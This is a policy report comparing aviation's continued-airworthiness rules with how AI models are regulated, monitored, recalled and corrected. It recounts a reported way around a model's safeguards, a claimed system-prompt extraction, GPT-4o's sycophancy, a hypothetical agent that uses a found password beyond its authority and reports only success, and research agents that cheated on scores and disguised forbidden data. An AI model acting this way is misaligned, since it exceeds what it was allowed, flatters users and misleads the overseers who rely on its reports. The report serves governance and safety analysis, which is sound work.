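2. Measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has led to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level.
3. Restricting the model's supply, withdrawing it, or recalling it.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

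The evaluation behind the second kind of measure could be thorough. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including source code. It must first consult a board of member states. *Article 91* also lets the Commission ask the provider for documents.

The third kind requires no specific finding. On paper, the Commission could therefore recall a model without the evaluation it must have before requesting a milder measure, although it would have to show that the recall was necessary and appropriate. EASA, by contrast, must find an unsafe condition before it issues a directive. A court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall, but providers and their customers cannot tell in advance how much would be enough.

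The Commission may also talk to the provider before requesting anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A binding offer is better than the telephone agreement between the FAA and McDonnell Douglas over the DC-10's cargo door, which left the company free to treat the correction as voluntary.

Article 93 does not apply to deployers. This hardly matters if the developer hosts the model, because it can switch the model off for everyone. But if a customer has a copy on a closed system, the Commission can only order the developer to ask for it back. The developer also cannot recall published weights from people it cannot identify.

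National authorities can fill some of this gap by requiring a deployer to correct or stop using an AI system that presents a risk. But they act against particular systems, so if a flaw in one model affected products in 20 countries, several authorities might have to find the same flaw separately.

The July amendments reduce the problem where a developer also builds the product. When one corporate group supplies both a general-purpose model and an AI system built on it, the AI Office now generally supervises the system and any deployers in that group. National authorities still supervise other deployers. This somewhat resembles the division between the State of Design and the State of Registry, but the Commission cannot issue a technical order that national authorities then apply to every deployer.

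The arrangement may also be slow. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under its supervision, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. By comparison, EASA ordered the correction of the Airbus A320's flight computers 29 days after the flight that revealed the problem.

There appears to be no public case yet of the Commission using its Article 93 powers. The clearest example of a government taking a frontier model out of service comes from the United States, which used a law that has little to do with product safety.

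### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved organisations. Researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report.

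On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and that Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July. A group of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there.

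#### What customers had to do

Customers had no time to prepare, and any product that depended on Fable 5 needed another model that evening. Anthropic's older models remained available, but a company that switched to one still had to check that its product worked. By contrast, EASA's urgent order on the A380 let airlines fly the empty aircraft to a suitable hangar.

If Anthropic had restored access with the controls still in force, customers would have faced a different problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that they might have to prevent foreign employees and contractors from reaching the model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. They would first have had to find every system that sent requests to Fable 5.

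#### Whether the order was justified

Anthropic objected that the government had not given specific reasons in its letter and had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. An aviation authority would have asked whether other products posed the same danger and, if so, whether they needed an order too.

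Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. A government can also be right to act before it has proof, as the aviation authorities did with the A320. But the aviation authorities ordered a correction that most airlines could make in a few hours, whereas the order to Anthropic did not specify what would make Fable 5 acceptable again.

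Export control was also a poor legal basis for addressing a safety problem. It limits who may have a product, so Americans could lawfully have used Fable 5 even if its safeguards were defective. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users.

#### How the suspension ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the method more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked more of customers' harmless programming requests.

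The Commerce Department dropped its restrictions after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to tell the government promptly about significant ways around its safeguards and to share the new safeguards for testing. These promises resemble a certificate holder's duties to report and correct defects, but they were negotiated with one company and do not bind its competitors.

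Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a way to rate how serious such a discovery is. They propose rating it by how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method works for, and how easy the method is to use and to find. A common scale would help a regulator decide when a flaw justifies an order, as risk estimates help the FAA. Rating the attacker's gain would have been particularly useful in June, since Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed mainly about that.

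### Informing companies that build on a model

Article 53 requires a provider to give companies that build products on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The provider must keep this information up to date but may protect trade secrets. Like a type certificate holder's maintenance instructions, this information is meant to help a company use a design it did not create.

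If the weights and certain other details of a model are public under a free and open-source licence, the provider is exempt from this duty, unless the model has systemic risk.

A company that doesn't get the information can complain to the European Commission through a channel for such cases, although a complaint does not guarantee a quick answer. An airline that cannot get maintenance instructions from a manufacturer might want a similar channel.

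Article 53 does not expressly require the provider to warn every customer as soon as it finds a new defect. A developer could update a document on its website without telling anyone that the change affects their safety. UPS received two letters about the MD-11's bearings and still did not understand the danger, so a duty to publish information would not be enough unless the developer also made the important change clear.

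### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original's training computation and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations instead.

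Very few companies will reach this limit. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the training text. If the bank fine-tuned a model with 200 billion weights on 100 million tokens of old correspondence, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The limit, a third of 10²⁵ operations, is about 28,000 times as high. The bank would therefore not become the model's provider, even if its fine-tuning caused the leak.

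The amount of computation used is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, while a much larger amount may only improve its Portuguese. EASA classifies a change to an aircraft by its effect on airworthiness, not by the amount of work involved. But a company can usually apply the Commission's test before it starts fine-tuning, whereas it may not discover the effect until much later. The Commission also calls the test indicative, so it could presumably depart from it in an unusual case.

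A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible mainly for its own modification, much like the holder of a supplemental type certificate. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

#### What deployers owe

The bank is still responsible for the assistant it built, because the AI Act regulates an *AI system*, the working product, separately from the model inside it. The bank's duties depend on what the system is for. Systems for tasks such as hiring, education or assessing creditworthiness are normally *high-risk*, while an assistant that answers ordinary account questions usually is not.

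The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer of a high-risk system duties similar to an airline's. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must tell the supplier and the authority and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the supplier. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

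These duties would give developers and authorities many of the reports they now lack, but the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a deployer would normally report to the company that supplied the system, which may not be the developer of the model. The developer might then hear of a problem only if the supplier passed it on. In aviation, the report goes to whoever is responsible for the design.

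### Staying capable and retiring a model

Signatories to the Code agree to make particular people responsible for systemic risk and to give them adequate resources. The AI Act does not otherwise require a provider to show that its organisation is competent, whereas EASA requires this of an aircraft's designer. The Act also does not restrict who may acquire a model. A failing company could sell the weights to a buyer that employs none of the company's engineers, and the buyer would have a provider's duties only if it placed the model on the market.

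The AI Act also does not require a developer to keep a model running or support it for any set period. A company that builds a product on a hosted model must rely on its contract, as EnComm had to rely on whatever BAE had promised about the ATP. Retirement is less dangerous for a hosted model than for an aircraft, because the model stops running when support ends. But a copy on a customer's system may keep running for years without anyone maintaining it.

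Two general EU laws on products go somewhat further. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer may be liable if an update introduces a defect, or if a product becomes dangerous because the manufacturer failed to supply a safety update within its control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable as a manufacturer.

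The directive therefore gives developers a financial reason to correct models after release, which Part 21 does not give aircraft manufacturers. But it covers only harm to people, such as injury, damage to their property or the loss of personal data files. If a faulty model only cost the bank money, the bank would have to rely on its contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From December 2027, it will require manufacturers to deal with security weaknesses throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These deadlines are much closer than the Code's to those in aviation.

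The Cyber Resilience Act probably covers commercial software that contains a model and that customers install themselves. It is less likely to cover a model offered only as an online service, and it is unclear whether it covers weights supplied on their own. Where it applies, a high-risk AI system that meets its security requirements also counts as meeting the corresponding requirements in the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security weaknesses, so it would not help much if a model gave dangerous medical advice without an attacker's involvement.

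## Whether a developer can diagnose and correct a model in service

A law requiring a developer to correct its model would achieve little if the developer did not know how. In aviation, the steps run from detecting a fault to installing the correction on every aircraft. AI developers can already do some of the equivalent steps quickly but have trouble with others, as a hypothetical defect illustrates.

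Suppose several hundred companies use the same frontier model as an agent that repairs their software. Each company tells the agent which project it may change. About once in 100,000 tasks, when a repair fails because of a fault in a neighbouring project, the agent finds a password in an old file, logs in and changes that project too. In its final message, it tells the user only that the repair worked.

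### Detecting the defect

The developer would probably miss this before release, because a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of showing it even once. If customers then run a million tasks a day, the agent will exceed its authority about ten times a day. Those cases may still go unnoticed, because users who asked for a repair and got one may well give the agent a good rating.

Good ratings misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the usual evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included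 no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday real use had clearly exposed a problem that the review had missed. But sycophancy is easier to notice than a misused password, because it appears in ordinary conversation, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

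To find the agent's defect, the developer would have to search its agents' activity records for signs such as logins with passwords the customer had not supplied. It would also need to know what each customer had allowed, which may be recorded only in the customer's own access rules.

OpenAI at least had a written standard for judging the update. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he was concerned the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Mechanics can find some faulty aircraft by comparing them with the approved design, but comparing copies of GPT-4o with the weights OpenAI released would not have revealed the sycophancy, because the released version itself had the problem.

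### Finding the cause

A developer can start by changing one thing at a time, running the same task with the previous version of the model, then with a different scaffold, then without the password in the old file. If only the new weights produce the behaviour, the latest round of training is the likely cause. The developer needs detailed records to recreate the situation in which the agent went wrong.

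Finding out what in the training was responsible is harder. OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Four days after it began withdrawing the update, OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part".

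Outsiders had less information. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, from before and after the withdrawal. Fortune reported that he pointed to differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, so a difference between the two versions does not show that the earlier version caused it.

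Investigators of the UPS crash could trace the fatigue cracks to a groove in the bearing. Engineers cannot trace faults in a neural network this way, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. They can connect each part of a conventional equipment design to the requirement it serves, but they cannot do this for a neural network's weights. They may not even be able to identify all the ways the network could fail.

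A developer may therefore be able to tell which version introduced a defect without being able to explain the defect. That is enough if going back to the previous version is acceptable, as it was for most of the affected A320s, but not if every version has the defect or the developer wants to keep the update's improvements.

### Estimating the risk

For the agent, aviation's basic formula becomes:

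**Expected serious incidents = tasks × rate of exceeding authority × probability of serious harm when it happens**

If a model performs a million tasks a day, a fault occurs in 1 task out of 100,000, and 1 fault in 500 causes serious harm, the developer should expect 0.02 serious incidents a day, or about seven a year. However, a real developer would have difficulty estimating each of these numbers.

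A developer can count tasks most easily if it hosts the model. Even then, one task may take a minute and another two days, and the longer task has many more chances to go wrong. Aviation measures use in flight hours and flight cycles, but AI has no equally settled unit.

The rate depends on the scaffold and on how people phrase their instructions. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites earlier research in which minor changes to the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A rate the developer measures with its own prompts may therefore be wrong for a customer's prompts.

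The probability of serious harm depends mostly on what the agent can reach. An agent that changes a neighbouring project might break a test page at one company and stop payments at another. Deployers know what an agent can reach better than the developer does, and there is no long accident record, like the one for aircraft, from which to calculate an average.

The formula also does not show whether failures will happen separately or all at once. Suppose 100 companies use the agent and each has a 1% chance of a serious incident in a given week. The expected number of incidents that week is one. If the incidents are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same week is less than one in 10 million. But the agents all have the same weights, so a change in widely used software might trigger the same mistake in all of them. If that happens in one week out of 100, the average is still one incident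 a week, but all 100 incidents occur in the same week.

Shared weights also make a second copy of the model less useful as a check on the first. If each copy misjudged one login in 100, and their errors were independent, both would misjudge the same login only once in 10,000. The second copy adds much less protection if the two tend to make the same mistakes, as with the second lug on the MD-11.

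#### A proposal to certify a failure rate

Levy and Perl want a public authority to limit such risks by setting the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. Before release, the developer would then have to show by a statistical test that the system stays within the limit.

Their test is easiest to follow for a system that recognises pedestrians in photographs:

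1. Take a photograph that the system classifies correctly, and make many slightly altered versions, for example with glare or scratches on the lens.
2. For each version, record how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and transform them mathematically if they do not.
4. Use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would lead to a wrong answer.
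5. Repeat this for a random sample of photographs, average the results and add a margin of error.

The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the authority's limit. A regulator could repeat the test without access to the weights, and the developer would have to repeat it after every material update. On small networks for which researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were less than 1% off.

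The method is a poor fit for the invented agent. When random typing errors are added to a language model's input, its confidence scores often do not follow a normal distribution, even after being transformed. In those cases the formal guarantee does not hold, though the estimates can still be accurate (within 0.17 percentage points in one exhaustive check). The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, which would be very hard to define for an agent that works on hundreds of companies' software. Exceeding authority also involves a series of actions rather than a single error such as mislabelling a picture.

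Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured result. They calculate their margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious formula that works for many kinds of data. Reducing the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion sampled photographs, even if the system never made a mistake.

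Counting failures would be more practical for the agent. If it completed about 460,000 representative tasks without exceeding its authority, the developer could be 99% confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. Making the tasks representative would be difficult.

### Changing permissions, filters or weights

The quickest correction is for each company to delete the old password or give the agent an account that works in only one project, neither of which requires changing the model. This blocks that route whatever caused the behaviour, but every deployer has to do it, and some agents may need the access for legitimate work.

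If the developer hosts the model, it can add a *filter*, such as a classifier, that blocks some requests, answers or actions. A filter could stop the agent from using any password that the customer had not supplied. It would probably also block some legitimate logins, as the new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked harmless programming requests. The developer can also change the system prompt to tell the model to stay within the named project. This is fast, but the model may not follow the instruction.

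Retraining the model changes the weights, so it could reduce the behaviour in every scaffold, including ones the developer has never seen. But the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so training that improves one thing can make another worse, which engineers call a *regression*. After retraining, the agent might ask for permission at every step or refuse to use passwords that customers had given it. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a regression caused by changes that OpenAI had meant as improvements.

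#### Ten defects and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that developers can train out a known defect. AI agents did the research, working on ten defects one at a time. The defects included deception, sycophancy, revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The models the agents tried to correct were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

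For each defect, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent studied earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one processor to apply it. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five tests of the defect, and the agent tried again. The rules prohibited using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.

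The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

**Share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)**

If a model improves from 40% to 85%, for example, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also disqualified methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

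For all ten defects, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the defect in nearly all the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues tried. However, when agents had only one test to improve on, the results did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the defects. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

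The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can find useful corrections cheaply than that they are better researchers than humans.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data to correct all ten defects together in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score in these same simulated conversations, so the 65% may overstate the model's performance.

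*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports that an automated agent reduced sycophancy and political bias. Both studies came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and independent replication would make the results more convincing.

The invented defect would be harder to correct than most of these. The developer would first need a test that reproduced it, since the agents can improve only what they can measure. Each attempt might also take the software agent hours, so the researchers could try far fewer methods. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which matters for a model that the developer keeps updating.

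A developer that used automated researchers would also have to supervise them. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

### Verifying the correction

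After retraining, the developer has to check that the defect is gone and that nothing important has got worse. To be 95% confident that the agent now exceeds its authority less than once in a million tasks, it needs about three million representative tasks without a failure. It can learn much more from each test if it can recreate the trigger. If the old version used the password in one in five such tests, a few hundred tests would be enough to show a large improvement, though only for that trigger.

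Aircraft designers can supplement tests with analysis, but AI developers have weaker methods of analysis and must rely more on testing and on monitoring after release. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

A model may also behave better in a test than in use if it recognises the test. In the larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected corrections that made a model more likely to recognise tests or to refuse harmless requests.

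*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that automated safety research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving the developer confident in an unsafe model. The danger is greater for defects that are hard to judge, such as subtle deception, than for those a program can usually check from a log, such as the agent changing the wrong project.

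### Installing it everywhere

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o quickly because it controlled every copy in ChatGPT. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new problems. Users did not have to do anything, whereas mechanics had to visit each A320 to reverse its update.

Returning to an earlier version only works if the developer has kept one that is safer. If every version of the invented agent misuses passwords, going back will not help. OpenAI was also correcting its own application. When other companies have built products on a model, suddenly reverting it can break those products, so the developer may have to choose between acting immediately and giving its customers time to test.

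The developer cannot force the same change on copies that others hold, because a customer with a closed system decides whether to install corrected weights. A customer that has fine-tuned its copy must also repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version and test the result. Until then, restricting the agent's permissions may be the most practical correction.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The developer can issue a warning and a corrected version, but people who never see the warning will keep using the old one, and attackers may prefer it.

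### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators must also decide how to handle equipment whose behaviour comes from training. The FAA released its roadmap for this in August 2024 (FAA, 2024). The roadmap distinguishes *learned AI*, which stops changing before it enters service, from *learning AI*, which keeps changing in use.

Learned AI fits the existing system fairly well. The designer trains it, shows that it is safe, and monitors it in service as part of the aircraft's normal safety programme. The designer may use flight data to train a better version, but must show that each new version is safe before installing it. The FAA recognises that this limits how often a designer can issue updates. By comparison, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

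Nobody can approve each version of a learning AI, because the system may change on every flight. A regulator would have to approve the way it learns and be confident that it would not learn something dangerous. The FAA treats this as a subject for research and, according to the commentary *Static vs. Dynamic*, expects that stage to last more than three years.

A frontier model with fixed weights resembles what the FAA calls learned AI, but an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the effects of sycophancy worse. A regulator applying the FAA's distinction to AI agents would therefore have to consider the scaffold as well as the model.

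The FAA also insists on treating AI as a computer program, not a person, partly to keep responsibility clear. When equipment takes over a pilot's task, the FAA expects responsibility for that task to move from the pilot to the system's designer. By the same reasoning, companies that give software agents more independence should take on more responsibility for what those agents do. This would apply to deployers as well as developers, since a deployer that builds the scaffold is also a designer.

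EASA is further along in writing rules, but they are not yet in force. In November 2025 it proposed general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

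In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on "advanced automation", in which a person has little or no part in decisions as they happen. The invented agent would probably fall into this category when it works unsupervised.

EASA has been working on approvals for individual systems. One uses AI to detect other air traffic, and EASA's AI programme manager expected continuous safety assessment to support it in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

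## Proposals for a design authority for AI models, and the objections

EASA can require continuous safety assessment of an AI system in an aircraft because it already approves the aircraft and oversees the company that designed it. No authority has the same role for general-purpose AI models. *Certified Safe*, an August 2024 report that adapts the FAA's type certification to frontier AI, comes closest to proposing one. Under its proposal, a developer would need a new regulator's approval before training a model and again before releasing it, and would have further duties while people used it.

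### Certification before release

A developer would enter the process if it planned to train a model with more computation than a set threshold. Before training began, it would describe the model, forecast how the model's abilities would grow, and show that it had the agreed safety and security measures in place. During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up a *certification basis*, the list of requirements the model had to meet before release, and plan experiments to test each requirement.

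The developer would run the experiments after training. The regulator, with full access to the model, would check the results and repeat a sample of the tests, possibly without telling the developer which ones.

The experiments should bring out the worst the model could do in the setting for which the developer wants approval. If customers can fine-tune the model in that setting, for example, the testers should consider fine-tuning it too.

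If the model passed, the regulator would issue a *model deployment card* setting the conditions for its release. Any other release would be illegal. The card could also require a shutdown procedure, outside monitoring, or security measures at the data centres that ran the model.

### What the developer and the host would do afterwards

Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator would write *instructions for continued safety* and issue them with the card, and the developer would have to follow them. The name comes from aviation's instructions for continued airworthiness, which the designer writes.

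After release, the developer would have to:

- **Repeat the capability tests** with the regulator, using the best techniques then available, because a new scaffold may let an old model do something new.
- **Tell the regulator before fine-tuning the model** to correct a problem. People could normally keep using the model while the developer and regulator repeated a sample of the tests, depending on how significant the change was.
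- **Accept inspections**, after which the regulator could fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

A central database would hold reports of harm and near misses. Certificates would not need regular renewal, since newer models would soon overtake the certified ones.

Under the proposal, developers are expected to correct problems, but its post-deployment part has no equivalent of the American rule that requires a certificate holder to design a correction. It also places few duties on anyone else. Inspectors could visit a cloud company's data centre, and the card could set security rules for it, but the company would have no stated duty to report failures or install a corrected version. A deployer would have no duties like an airline's. If the bank's assistant revealed customers' details, these rules would not require the bank to tell anyone. The re-testing rule covers only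 the developer's own fine-tuning, so the bank's would not trigger it.

*Certified Safe* grades twelve difficulties facing its own scheme and calls five "deep", meaning the scheme needs much more work before it could succeed. The five are writing an adequate list of requirements, proving that a model meets them, catching a developer that secretly uses an uncertified model, keeping the computation threshold useful, and avoiding delays that would end the United States' lead in AI.

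The proposal also dates from an earlier stage of AI regulation. In August 2024, the only American measures it could cite were reporting requirements in an executive order, which no existing model was large enough to trigger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU, California and New York have since imposed duties on developers, but none requires a regulator's approval before release.

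### Duties for companies that modify a model

Later work has dealt more fully with the companies that build on a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers anyone who modifies another company's model, including by fine-tuning it or adding a scaffold. The bank would count as a downstream developer, but a company that used the model unchanged would not.

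Governments would regulate the original developer first, requiring it to consider how others might modify its model and, where feasible, to guard against dangerous modifications. They would also issue voluntary guidance, which could ask modifiers to report incidents and developers to warn modifiers of risks.

If modified models still caused enough harm, governments could directly regulate some of those who modify models. Williams and colleagues suggest regulating companies that knowingly make a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards or have other reason to believe that their modification could create an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register with the authority and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken effective measures against it.

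Williams and colleagues cite the supplemental type certificate as a precedent, although their rule would cover far fewer changes than the aviation rule does. Their rule would still cover some small but dangerous modifications that the European Commission's computation test misses. But modifiers would often have to judge for themselves whether the rule applied to them, and a company that didn't understand the original model might judge badly.

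### Audits, liability and written instructions

Kierans and colleagues would rely more on courts and independent auditors. A developer already owes a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. They propose that developers document the capabilities they discover during training and the safety decisions they make, and that outside auditors check this work. They model the audits on DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which requires a company to be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

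A developer that passed could receive a certificate limiting its liability, much as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of American nuclear operators. Kierans and colleagues would also hold developers responsible for some misuse by others, just as a nuclear operator with inadequate security can be liable for what an intruder does.

The limit on liability would give developers a reason to seek certification, but certified developers would also have less to lose by leaving known defects uncorrected. The limit would be safer if it lapsed when a developer stopped monitoring and correcting its model, rather than being granted permanently at release.

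Zietsman (2026) argues in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that DO-178C does not work for the model itself. Like the FAA, he notes that engineers cannot trace a neural network to its requirements as they can ordinary code. He would instead apply aviation's principles to the documents that tell an AI system what to do, such as a system prompt or a company's policy for its agents. Each document would define success, explain how to check the results, and state when it needs review.

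He takes the last requirement from DO-330, aviation's standard for the software tools that engineers use in certification. Engineers can reuse a tool without a new approval if neither the tool nor its working environment has changed. If the environment has changed, they must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool has changed, they must work out which parts of the approval still hold and renew the rest. By analogy, if the bank let its assistant make payments as well as answer questions, the bank would have to show that its old instructions were still adequate.

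Zietsman had five AI models score 34 such documents against seven criteria. None of the documents stated when it would need review, and 32 scored less than half the available points. He acknowledges that using a scoring system he designed himself is circular. The failure rate also depends heavily on the criteria, since only 37% of documents failed under an earlier version with five criteria. There is no evidence yet that higher-scoring documents lead to fewer accidents, and a model may ignore even complete instructions. Still, a deployer can review its own documents without access to the model's weights, so this is one of the few operator's duties that the bank could carry out alone.

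### Certification across borders

A model may be developed in one country, hosted in another and used in a hundred, so separate approval in each country would be slow and repetitive. Aviation authorities can avoid some of this repetition by relying on one another's work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) monitors whether countries adopt good regulations, and that some bodies of this kind also check whether countries enforce them.

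An equivalent body for AI could assess national regulators, while each regulator assessed the developers in its own country. Countries whose regulators passed could then accept one another's certificates. The international body would not need to hold any company's weights, which should make governments more willing to join. But a regulator that passed could still make a bad decision, as the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash, so countries would need to keep the power to act alone.

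*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends two certificates, one for how a company manages AI and one for the product. This closely resembles Europe's separate approvals for an aircraft's design organisation and its type design.

Some arrangements for mutual recognition already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) measures a country's cross-border capacity partly by whether its national accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement. Such arrangements help countries trust one another's certifying bodies, but they do not define a safe frontier model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats ICAO's combination of standards, oversight, investigation and audits as instructive but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

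### Three ways to divide the duties

These proposals suggest three broad designs. Under *certification before release*, a regulator approves each model, as in *Certified Safe*. Under *continuing duties without prior approval*, a developer may release a model but must then monitor it and correct defects, and hosts and deployers also have duties. Under *hosting-only duties*, the developer is responsible only for copies it runs itself.

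| Duty | Certification before release | Continuing duties without prior approval | Hosting-only duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to release the model | Regulator, using the developer's evidence | Developer | Developer |
| Monitor and test it after release | Developer and regulator | Developer, with reports from hosts and deployers | Developer, for copies it hosts |
| Report dangerous failures | Mainly the developer | Developer, host and deployer | Developer, for copies it hosts |
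| Design a correction | Developer, though not expressly required | Developer for the original model; modifier for its own changes | Developer, for copies it hosts |
| Install the correction | Developer on its own copies; no stated duty for other hosts | Whoever hosts the copy | Developer, for copies it hosts |
| Check that the model suits a particular product | Developer must keep to the deployment card; no stated duty for deployers | Deployer | Deployer, if other laws require it |

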